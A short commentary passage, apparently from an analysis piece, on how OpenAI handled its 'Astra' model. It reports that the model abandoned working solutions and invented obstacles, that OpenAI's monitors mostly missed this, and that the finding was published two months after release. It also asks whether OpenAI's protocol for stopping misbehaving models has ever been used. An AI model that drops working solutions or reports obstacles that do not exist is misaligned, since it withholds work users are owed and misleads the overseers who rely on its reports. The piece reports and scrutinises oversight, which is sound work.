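The Astra case is the clearest test so far of whether OpenAI now notices trouble sooner. Staff saw the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles, and OpenAI investigated and published what it found. This was better than July in one respect, since no victim had to discover the problem first. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company has not found the exact cause. It published the finding about two months after clearing Astra for release.

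The case was also easier than July's. Nobody outside OpenAI was in danger and no agent was spreading through a network, so it did not test whether staff would stop something quickly. OpenAI wrote its new protocol for misbehaving models for cases that do require a quick stop, but it has not published an example of anyone using it. One dated account of a real alert, showing who paused the work, how soon, and what they knew at the time, would be better evidence of whether OpenAI has recovered than another quiet three months.
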